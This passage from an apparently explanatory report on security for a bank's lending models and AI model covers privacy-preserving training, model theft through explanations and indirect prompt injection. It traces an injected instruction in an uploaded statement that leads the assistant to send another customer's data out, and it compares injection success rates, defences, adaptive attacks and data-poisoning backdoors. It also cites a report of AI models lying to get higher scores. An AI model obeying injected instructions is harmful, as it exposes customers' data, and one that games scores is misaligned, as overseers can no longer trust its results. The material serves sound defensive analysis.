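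Wahdany and colleagues' own method, TabPATE, did much better. It divides the private records among several copies of TabPFN and has them vote on made-up applications. It then adds noise to the votes and gives the final model only the made-up applications and the resulting labels. As in the partition-and-vote defence against poisoning, each private record can affect only one voter. TabPATE reached 71.2% at $\varepsilon = 10$ but only 55.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$. On the German loans, it reduced LiRA to near chance at both settings, so at $\varepsilon = 10$ the protection in practice was much stronger than the guarantee.

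Privacy protection may reduce accuracy more for a lender that sets interest rates than for one that only approves or rejects applications, because the model must predict a number. When Wahdany and colleagues used TabPATE to predict numbers in eight datasets on subjects such as house prices, its average error was nearly double that of the model without privacy protection.

The loss of accuracy is unlikely to be equal across borrowers. If 400 of the 40,000 borrowers have thin credit files, they have 1% of the influence on the weights, but the noise is as large for them as for everyone else. The model also tends to fit unusual borrowers badly at first, so their loans produce the largest changes, which step 2 then shrinks. The average AUC could fall by 0.01 while the AUC for thin-file applicants falls by several times as much. A lender should therefore measure the loss separately for each group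 before adopting the method.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent model theft. Tramèr and colleagues show why with a model that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero, so it is perfectly private, yet anyone can copy it. For a small scoring model, limits on complexity and coarser outputs are probably better first steps. Differential privacy makes more sense for a large, flexible model that many outsiders can query.

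### Giving reasons without giving away the model

A lender can't refuse to explain its credit decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated credit assessment. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

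The court described something close to a counterfactual explanation, which shows an applicant a similar application that would have succeeded. In the DeepFool example, the nearest application that the two-input lender would approve had a utilisation 0.081 lower and an income 0.054 higher than the refused applicant's. The boundary between approval and refusal is a straight line, and the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle. The ratio of the two changes, 3 to 2, is therefore also the ratio of the model's weights, so this one explanation reveals the entire boundary.

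Otto and colleagues prove that the same is true for any number of inputs and that the result depends on how the lender measures "nearest". The table applies their results and the earlier calculations to the model with ten inputs.

| What each answer contains | Answers a thief needs | What he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | About 550 | The boundary |
| Exact probability | 11 | The whole model |
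| Exact contribution of each input to the log-odds | 2 | All ten weights |
| Nearest successful application, by straight-line distance | 1 | The boundary |
| Nearest successful application, by the sum of the changes | At most 11 | The boundary |
| The same, with a safety margin | At most 22, half of them plain decisions | The boundary |

Measuring by the sum of the changes helps because the nearest successful application then usually differs in only one input. The two-input lender would tell its applicant to reduce her utilisation by 0.117 and leave her income alone, which is also easier advice to follow. The proofs assume exact answers and inputs that can take any value, so a real lender with categorical inputs and age limits would reveal somewhat less.

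Ranked reasons without numbers seem much safer. Magara and colleagues tested whether knowing which inputs mattered most helps a thief copy a model. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, thieves who used the rankings from SHAP, a common explanation method, did no better on average than thieves who picked inputs at random, who came out 0.16 percentage points ahead. The study tested one family of attacks on small public datasets, so there may be better ways to exploit rankings. Still, a notice that lists "card utilisation" and "length of credit history" appears to tell a thief little beyond what the refusal already does. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

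Hiding part of an explanation does little to prevent theft if the thief can estimate that part. LIME, another explanation method, also returns the edges of the ranges into which it sorts each input, and these improved the theft by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of the background data, and Magara and colleagues could calculate equally useful ones from a small sample of their own. With these and a better search, their attack beat the earlier one even when the earlier one used the lender's edges. The lender's edges were clearly better only when the thief's sample lacked most of the categories the model predicts.

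Explanations can expose borrowers too. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations. One infers whether an application was in the model's training data from the distance between the application and its counterfactual. On home-equity credit line data, this attack identified 5.1% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. In several tests on two other datasets, it was close to guessing.

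A lender can limit the leak and still comply by giving full reasons only after a formal application with a verified identity, and none on the quote page. If it offers counterfactuals, it can give each applicant only one, since a varied set reveals more of the decision boundary. It can also round the target to a stricter value. For example, the two-input applicant needs a utilisation below 0.483, so the lender can tell her to get below 45%, which is still correct advice but hides the exact threshold.

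Adding random noise to explanations is less attractive. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues review, a small amount of noise changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Enough noise to prevent theft might also change which reason is listed first, and the lender would then give a refused applicant a false reason.

The lender also has to protect explanations it has already issued. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a customer's private inputs from a stored report of how much each input contributed to the model's output. The attacks work even if the customer's record was never in the training data, so differentially private training doesn't help. The lender should restrict access to these reports and encrypt them, just like the applications, and delete the contributions once it no longer needs them to defend the decision.

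## Protecting assistants from malicious instructions

Query limits and coarser outputs are designed for attackers who request information directly. But the bank's assistant reads documents from strangers and can look up customers' accounts, so an attacker can get it to request information for him by putting instructions in a document.

### Following one instruction through the bank

A loan officer asks the assistant to summarise a bank statement that an applicant uploaded. The statement contains an instruction to look up another customer's account and send the details to an outside address. The assistant has the officer's access rights, which cover every customer's account. The table shows each step from the upload to the theft.

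| Step | What happens | Controls that can act here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant uploads the document. | Getting the data directly from the other bank or the employer |
| 2 | The bank's software passes the document's text to the model, together with the officer's request. | Input filters, marking of untrusted text |
| 3 | The model treats the instruction as part of its task. | Adversarial training |
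| 4 | The model calls the account look-up for the other customer. | Least privilege, per-customer access enforced outside the model |
| 5 | The account data join the attacker's instruction in the text the model is working on. | Separation of reading from acting |
| 6 | The model calls a tool that can send data out, such as email. | Approval by a person, output checks |
| 7 | The data reach the attacker. | Logs and alerts, which limit how often it happens again |

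Filters, marking and adversarial training make the model less likely to follow a malicious instruction. Most of the later controls limit the damage if it does. Google lists agent permissions and user approval as controls for "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data, but not for prompt injection itself.

The document is dangerous because the assistant reads text from one person while using another person's access rights. It would do little harm if the applicant uploaded it in her own session in the bank's app, where the assistant can open only her accounts.

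### How often models follow injected instructions

The most resistant models now rarely follow an injected instruction, but some nearly always do if the attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports several of the tracker's results, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports another.

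Developers also publish results on Gray Swan's attacks in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table includes figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from a comparison published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Each percentage is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

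| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker, December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, December |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September |
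| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier, July |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two results, probably because the tests used different sets of attacks. Small differences between sources therefore mean little. The difference between 2% and 94% is far too large to explain that way, so a bank's choice of model is an important control. If 50 people a year each made 15 attempts on the bank's assistant, about one person would succeed at the rate for Opus 5, four at the rate for GPT-6 Astra and 47 at the rate for Nemotron.

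A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed 3% of the time, but the observed rate was 2%. The successes therefore seem to cluster in a few situations where the model is weak. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, it gave way on 17.8% of first attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

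Developers' own tests can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT-6 Astra, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models, and a model usually does best against the attacks it trained on. Gray Swan's attacks may also have been harder because they were curated.

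Deciding whether an attack has succeeded takes judgement. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, while fixed checks found 15.4%. These percentages don't measure the chance of a breach at a real bank, which also depends on how many people attack it and what the assistant can do.

### Filters and marked text

An input filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that examines each document before the assistant reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong general-purpose model. Without the filter, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The filter reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

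When the researchers generated new attacks with the filter in place, 8.2% succeeded overall and 13.2% in banking tasks. Both rates were higher than the fixed attacks had achieved with no filter. A bank using this filter would lose about two-fifths of the work its assistant could do, and an adaptive attacker could still largely get round it.

Filters block many harmless documents partly because ordinary documents often contain instructions. A bank statement may include an instruction to report errors within 60 days, and an invoice includes an instruction to pay. A filter that blocked every document containing a command would block much of a lender's mail.

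With marking, the bank's software labels outside text and tells the model to treat it only as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* notes. Marking takes little work and blocks no documents, so the bank may as well use it. But the labels reach the model in the same input as everything else, and the model can still follow instructions in the labeled text.

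*NetInjectBench* (2026) compared such measures on small open models that manage computer networks. With a safety instruction alone, 37.8% of the stronger attacks led to an unsafe action. Spotlighting lowered the rate, and a language model acting as judge brought it down to 15%. The benefit varied greatly between models. Safety instructions worked well on Llama3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-7B remained vulnerable even with spotlighting. A bank that changes models can't assume that its old safety instructions will still work.

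Combined safeguards can do much better than these individual measures. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

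### Adversarial training without a list of changes

Suppliers also train language models on attacks. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google DeepMind used an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request. The correct answer to that request is the training target, just as the true loan outcome is when a lender trains its scoring model on manipulated applications.

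Training a scoring model this way is much easier because the lender can list the few fields an applicant can change and search their plausible ranges.

A document has no such list. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{200}$, or $10^{1000}$, possible passages of 200 tokens. There is also no useful measure of how much two passages differ. An 8% increase in income is a small change, but removing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two pages with hardly a word in common can give the same instruction. PGD, the attack that searches within fixed limits, therefore has no limits to search within.

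The trainer therefore has to rely on attacks that people or another model can invent, and the trained model may still be vulnerable to others. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

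Adversarial training also serves a different purpose in an assistant than in credit scoring. A manipulated credit score causes harm as soon as the bank lends on it, whereas a manipulated assistant can steal data only through tools that the bank has connected and can restrict. Training reduces how often the bank has to rely on those restrictions. A bank that buys its assistant can't easily retrain the model, so it will mostly get this benefit by choosing one already trained to resist manipulation well.

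### Vassilev's theorem

No amount of testing can rule out an untried text that would get past an assistant's guardrails, which include filters, policies and monitoring. Vassilev, a NIST scientist who helped write the agency's taxonomy, argues that such a text always exists in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. As NIST states the result, no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

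The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number $n$. Only finitely many programs have a length of $n$ bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many unacceptable prompts $x$, it is therefore true that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.
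3. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some $x$. Someone could then write a program that tries every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is a million, that is 20 bits.
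5. For a large enough $n$, a program shorter than $n$ bits would output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept only a limited amount of text at a time.

The proof supports less than this conclusion. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the lengths of programs, which a filter doesn't need to know to block a harmful prompt. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no attack through, although it makes the assistant useless. Real models also accept only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, though it would be far too long to compile or use.

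The practical conclusion is probably still right, for a reason Vassilev gives informally. A useful filter has to judge what a text means, and there are practically unlimited ways to express the same intention. The results with adaptive attacks also support this conclusion, and David C similarly doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

The theorem does not establish how much it costs to find a prompt that gets past the guardrails. Its proof contains no method for finding one, and a prompt that works today may fail after the next update. If finding a working prompt costs $50,000 and the bank's data would sell for $5,000, a thief has no financial reason to try.

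NIST therefore recommends securing AI systems continuously rather than once and for all. It wants red teams to look constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to keep updating the guardrails against them, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. Google already takes a similar approach with its Workspace office software, using human red teams and outside programmes to find and catalogue new attacks.

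Protection is harder because attackers can reuse attacks that work. In a 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attacks often worked on several models, including one that succeeded between 45% and 58% of the time on three versions of Gemini. If a $50,000 attack works on the assistants of 20 banks, it costs only $2,500 per bank. Before buying an assistant, a bank should therefore ask how quickly the supplier fixes vulnerabilities to known attacks.

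Vassilev also counts access rules and approval workflows as guardrails. The theorem gives little reason to doubt the simplest of these. A rule that releases an account only if its customer number matches the open application doesn't interpret language, so it gives the same result whatever the prompt contains.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

For an assistant, least privilege mostly means removing tools. Summarising a bank statement requires neither email nor the account look-up, so the bank can switch both off for that task. Google recommends that an agent's permissions adapt to each request, within a fixed upper limit. If an officer asked for a balance, the assistant would then get the look-up for that question and lose it before opening the next uploaded file.

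Tasks that need the look-up can use per-customer access. When the officer opens an application, the bank's server gives the assistant temporary access to that applicant's records, and the account system refuses requests for anyone else's. The account system has to enforce this limit because an injected instruction can override the bank's instruction to the model not to open other accounts.

This control stops the theft at step 4 in the table. It wouldn't have helped at bunq, where the instruction arrived in the account owner's own session.

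*NetInjectBench* provides a rough comparison with measures that rely on the model's judgement. Blocking the most dangerous tool for everyone reduced unsafe actions to 5%, even under strong attacks. A policy gate, which lets an action through only if it carries the right authorisation, allowed no unsafe actions. That result was almost inevitable, because none of the attacks had the required authorisation. The study doesn't show what would happen if an attacker obtained it, for example by persuading an officer to approve a request.

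The bank can also use separate models to read documents and to act on them. One model, which has no tools, reads the payslip and fills in a form with the employer, the month and the net pay. Ordinary software checks that the net pay is a number and that the employer is on a list. A second model, which has tools, sees only the completed form. Because the net pay field accepts only a number, it can't carry an instruction to send account data. The bank has to leave out free-text fields such as "other remarks", since an instruction could reach the second model through them.

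Payments should need a person's approval. The approval request should come from the payment system and show the payee and amount from the actual order, because a hijacked assistant might describe the payment falsely. The bank should reserve these requests for payments, new payees and changed contact details, because an officer who gets 200 a day will soon approve them without reading them.

OpenAI tested a weaker form of approval, in which instructions tell the model when to stop and ask the user. In deliberately ambiguous office tasks, the instructions reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data at about the same rate without the instructions (4.3%) as with them (4.5%). These tests measured the models' own mistakes and involved no attacker. An attacker could try to persuade the model not to ask, which is another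 reason to put the approval step in the payment system.

The risk also depends on how specific the customer's request is. *AutoDojo* sorted its tasks by how much the user left for the assistant to decide. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. An instruction in an invoice can more easily change what the assistant does if the customer says "deal with this bill" than if the customer says "pay €40 to the electricity company". The bank's app could therefore ask the customer for the payee and the amount before the assistant opens the invoice.

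Output checks are the last chance to stop data from leaving the bank. They can remove links to any website except the bank's own, and block messages that would send account details to anyone but the account holder. Restricting destinations is more dependable than searching for sensitive content, because the bank can list every permitted address but not every way to express a balance. Restricting links also protects customers from fake log-in requests in the assistant's replies.

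### Documents the assistant retrieves

Many assistants search a library of documents before they answer and add the most relevant passages to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps a bank's assistant answer questions about fees or the complaints procedure. It also means that a malicious document can affect requests made long after it was stored. If the bank files customers' letters in the same library as its own guides, malicious instructions in one customer's letter could affect another customer's conversation months later.

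An uploaded payslip affects one application, but a document in a shared library can reach everyone who asks a related question. The bank should therefore let only a few employees add to the shared library and keep each customer's letters in a separate store that the assistant searches only for that customer. The search should also apply the user's access rights before passing any results to the model.

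Removing a malicious document is much easier than removing poisoned training data. Once the bank deletes the file, the assistant can no longer retrieve it, and the model doesn't need retraining. The bank still has to check whether the assistant copied the instruction elsewhere. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) illustrates how an instruction in a database can pass from one agent to another, so even a summary written by the bank's own assistant may be unsafe for another assistant to read.

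An assistant that searches the web draws on the largest and least controlled collection of documents. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google researchers, who can examine two to three billion crawled pages a month, found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found pages with complete payment instructions for any agent able to pay. Neither team saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The bank's assistant has little need to browse the web, so the bank can avoid this risk by not giving it web access.

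### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines the separation of reading from acting with rules about where data can go. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but never the documents. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts values from documents when the program calls for them.
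3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the bank's policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

If the officer asks the assistant to read the net pay from a payslip and email the applicant a confirmation, the program extracts the net pay, gets the applicant's email address from the bank's records, and sends the message. An instruction in the payslip can change the value that the reading model returns, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. If a program takes an address from a document, the label shows that the address came from outside, and a policy can forbid sending account data to that address.

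CaMeL guarantees that text in a document can't change the plan, and that data reach a tool only if the policies allow it. The guarantee holds even if the model that reads the document follows every malicious instruction in it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as treating the language model as a black box.

The guarantee depends on the bank writing the right policies and on the interpreter enforcing them correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the programs' language, a restricted form of Python, because some of its features make information flow hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. The guarantee also doesn't cover the request, so an officer who pastes an attacker's text into it gives that text to the planning model.

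CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL therefore loses about one in twelve of the tasks the assistant could otherwise do. This is a much smaller loss than PIGuard caused, although the tests used different models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes the loss as comparatively modest, and the security as substantially better than that of spotlighting and two similar defences. PYMNTS notes that Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also controls the flow of information.

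Tasks are hardest for CaMeL when the next step depends on what a document says. An officer can't tell the assistant to do whatever a customer asks for in a letter, because the planning model never receives the letter. This limitation may matter little to a lender, since most of its work with documents follows a routine. The lender could have programmers write plans for its ten most common tasks and let officers pick one from a menu, which would make the planning model unnecessary.

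CaMeL doesn't stop instructions in a document from making its summary false. If a payslip for €4,000 contains an instruction to report €6,000, the reading model may return €6,000, which is a valid number for that step. If the officer copies the figure into the application, the label can still help, because the label records that the income came from the applicant's own document. The bank can program the scoring system to reject any income with that label until an employer or the tax office has confirmed it.

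## Testing, combining and paying for controls

Every control has a drawback for the bank. CaMeL prevents an assistant from completing about one task in twelve, and adversarial training causes a credit-scoring model to reject some honest borrowers. Before paying for a control, the bank should test whether it stops the attack it targets and whether it makes another attack easier.

### Attacking the defended system

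Suppose the bank wants to know whether adversarial training stops applicants from inflating their income. A fair test has five steps:

1. Write down the threat model. For example, an applicant wants one approval, can overstate her income by up to 20%, and will spend at most $200.
2. Attack the undefended model. An attack that fails here is too weak to test anything.
3. Install the control and compute the attack again from scratch, against the whole defended system, assuming the attacker knows about the control.
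4. Measure performance on honest applications, including separate results for groups such as people with thin credit files.
5. Convert the results into money.

Researchers often neglect to recompute the attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues probably did, which would explain why their model's AUC rose to 0.98 under attack.

Many published defences have failed once somebody attacked them properly. In image recognition, variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly broke defences from the leading conferences, and defences against backdoors, poisoning and membership inference fared similarly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where they adapted their attacks to 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Against most of the 12, more than 90% of attacks succeeded,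 although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adapted ones.

The team assumed attackers had ample computing power because it wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all. The 90% is therefore not a forecast of how often a thief would succeed against the bank.

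*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only set-up that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary software to check each reply before the user saw it. The bank should expect less from such a check, because the software in the test could probably search for the exact secrets, whereas an assistant can describe a customer's balance in many ways.

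A model can also pass a test because the attack itself is faulty. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) found that differentially private training sometimes distorts a model's gradients. Attacks that rely on gradients, such as FGSM and PGD, then fail, although the model may still be easy to fool. To detect this, the bank can run an attack that needs no gradients, such as MoEvA2, and try input changes that fooled the undefended model. If either fools the model more often than PGD does, the PGD result is unreliable.

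Kireev and colleagues set two minimum standards for a defended model. It should be harder to fool than the undefended model, and more accurate than a model that ignores every input an attacker can change. Adversarial training sometimes fails the second standard. On their card transactions, training against attackers with a budget of 30 gave an accuracy of 0.66, while leaving out the three changeable inputs gave 0.685 and made the attack impossible.

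### Results in money

AUC doesn't measure how much money the bank loses. A common estimate of the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank won't recover, times the amount owed. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* adds this up over all loans to measure the harm from an attack. A $10,000 loan with a 10% chance of default and 60% unrecoverable has an expected loss of $600. If the applicant lies and the model lowers her probability of default to 6%, the expected loss falls to $360, although the loan is as risky as before. When testing on old loans, the bank should therefore calculate losses from the actual outcomes, not the model's probabilities.

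The bank also has to count the honest borrowers it refuses. If a default costs $c_D$ and refusing someone who would have repaid costs $c_R$, the bank loses least by refusing anyone whose probability of default $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_R + c_D}$$

The bank loses least when its cut-off for the probability of default equals the cost of refusing a good borrower divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed default. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* puts the cost of a missed default on top instead, which would lead the bank to approve people who will probably default. With a missed default costing $6,000, the bank's cut-off of 0.15 is right if refusing a good borrower costs about $1,060. At that cost, a control that turns away 236 more good borrowers a year costs the bank about $250,000.

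Kireev and colleagues show that a defence can reduce the number of successful attacks without reducing the attackers' profits. They first trained models against attackers who would spend the same amount on any application, but real fraudsters will spend more to get a larger loan. Against such attackers, this training did little to help on the Home Credit data, and one version increased their average profit. They then trained models against attackers whose budget grew with the possible gain. The mildest version of this training reduced the attack's success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 0.68, the same as the undefended model's.

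This method depends on good estimates of what attackers spend and gain. The bank can estimate cautiously, because a model that resists someone who can forge a payslip for $100 should also resist someone who has to pay $500.

### When one control weakens another

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against evasion on image models, and all six made the models leak more about which images they were trained on. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing is right half the time, their membership inference attack was right 57% of the time against an ordinary model and about 75% against an adversarially trained one. More robust models leaked more, with the attack's accuracy rising from 67% to 72% and then 76% as the researchers twice doubled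 the size of the image changes used in training.

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains how adversarial training can reveal whether a record was in the training data. The training teaches a model to give steady answers when a training record is altered slightly, but the model is less steady on new records. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the model withstood attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a record slightly and check whether the model stays confident, which would suggest that the model was trained on it.

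Newer work supports the direction of this effect but casts doubt on its size. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) used the stronger LiRA attack and identified 20% of the training examples of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The original LiRA tests identified 8.4% for an ordinary model, although the set-ups differ. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) concludes that LiRA is less effective than suggested by earlier tests, which often attacked overconfident models and assumed that half the candidates were training examples.

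How often a flag is correct depends heavily on the share of members among the people checked. If an employer checks 1,000 people and only 100 are borrowers, an attack that is right 75% of the time for both groups flags 75 borrowers and 225 other people.

The effect is probably small for a simple scoring model, which can't fit its training records almost perfectly as Song and colleagues' networks did. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides the closest evidence on tabular data, using models trained on US census records. Adversarial training raised an attacker's accuracy at inferring a person's race or sex by only about two percentage points. The researchers didn't test membership inference on these models, but they did try to copy them. The copies agreed with the originals 95% of the time after mild adversarial training and 98% after the strongest.

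Differential privacy can make evasion easier, but the results conflict. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) found that it sometimes reduced robustness and sometimes increased it. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) attributed much of the variation to two training settings, the limit on each record's influence and the learning rate. Different values can give the same privacy but very different robustness, and the most accurate settings aren't the most robust. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gave a theoretical argument that the added noise can make a model more vulnerable. A bank that uses differential privacy should therefore compare several settings under attack instead of choosing the most accurate.

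Some privacy defences have a similar problem. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against model inversion, which reconstructs training data, work because the model relies on patterns that an attacker can easily disturb.

Using adversarial training and differential privacy together can be much worse than using either alone. In Luo and Li's tests on CIFAR-10, adding noise to adversarial training cut accuracy on clean images from 81% to 39% and accuracy under attack from 36% to 24%. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that the altered copies of each record used in adversarial training also use up some of the privacy budget. Luo and Li's alternative penalises large differences in loss between training records, which discourages the model from memorising unusual ones. It reduced the share of training records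 that LiRA, a membership inference attack, identified from 20% to 12% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but it has no formal privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy can have the useful side effect of weakening a backdoor. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters by poisoning 67 of about 67,000 training records (0.1%). The backdoor worked 99% of the time after ordinary training and 2% of the time after differentially private training with $\varepsilon = 1$. With 673 poisoned records (1%), it still worked 50% of the time after private training, and with 3,367 (5%), private training made almost no difference. Private training also lowered the model's accuracy by six to eight percentage points. The fraud ring's two hundred loans are 0.5% of the bank's records, between the first two cases, so differential privacy might weaken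 its backdoor but probably wouldn't remove it.

Removing outliers to prevent poisoning can discard honest borrowers' records. On the census records, Waheed and colleagues scored each record by its contribution to correct predictions and removed the lowest 10%. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.8%, and removing 40% lowered it to 77.6%. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of such side effects, reports that outlier removal flags members of minorities too often. Removal may also fail to protect privacy, because the retrained model memorises other records instead. To limit the harm, the bank can have an employee check flagged loans and delete only those with a false entry.

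Controls on the bank's two systems can also interfere with each other. For example, verifying income with uploaded payslips gives every applicant a way to send hidden instructions to the assistant.

### What a second control is worth

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, and people manipulate 0.5% of them. If each of these 500 applications costs $6,000, the bank loses $3.0 million a year. Verifying every applicant's income costs $0.8 million and prevents 70% of the loss, or $2.1 million, leaving $0.9 million. Adversarial training then prevents 40% of the remainder, or $0.36 million, and costs $0.25 million in lost business, for a net gain of $0.11 million.

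If the bank introduces adversarial training first, the training prevents 40% of the full $3.0 million and seems far more valuable. The table shows each control's net gain in either position, at the assumed manipulation rate and at half that rate.

| Control | First, at 0.5% | Second, at 0.5% | First, at 0.25% | Second, at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | $1.30m | $0.46m | $0.25m | −$0.17m |
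| Adversarial training | $0.95m | $0.11m | $0.35m | −$0.07m |
| Both together | $1.41m | $1.41m | $0.18m | $0.18m |

The order doesn't change the total, but it changes how much each control seems to contribute. If two departments each measured their own control against the original $3.0 million, they would report a combined gain of $2.25 million, when the real gain is $1.41 million.

At half the manipulation rate, adversarial training loses $0.07 million if the bank already verifies incomes. Used alone, however, it is the best choice, because verification costs $0.8 million however few people lie. In general, a second control is worth buying if

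$$L\,(1-a)\,b > c$$

Here $L$ is the loss without controls, $a$ is the share of that loss the first control stops, $b$ is the share of the remaining loss the second control stops, and $c$ is the second control's cost. With the figures above, $L$ has to exceed about $2.1 million, which corresponds to a manipulation rate of 0.35%. Below about 0.31%, adversarial training alone beats verification alone, and below about 0.10% neither is worth its cost.

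The bank wouldn't know any of these numbers precisely. The $6,000 figure holds only if everyone who manipulates an application defaults. If a third of them repay, the loss without controls falls to $2.0 million and adversarial training is no longer worth adding.

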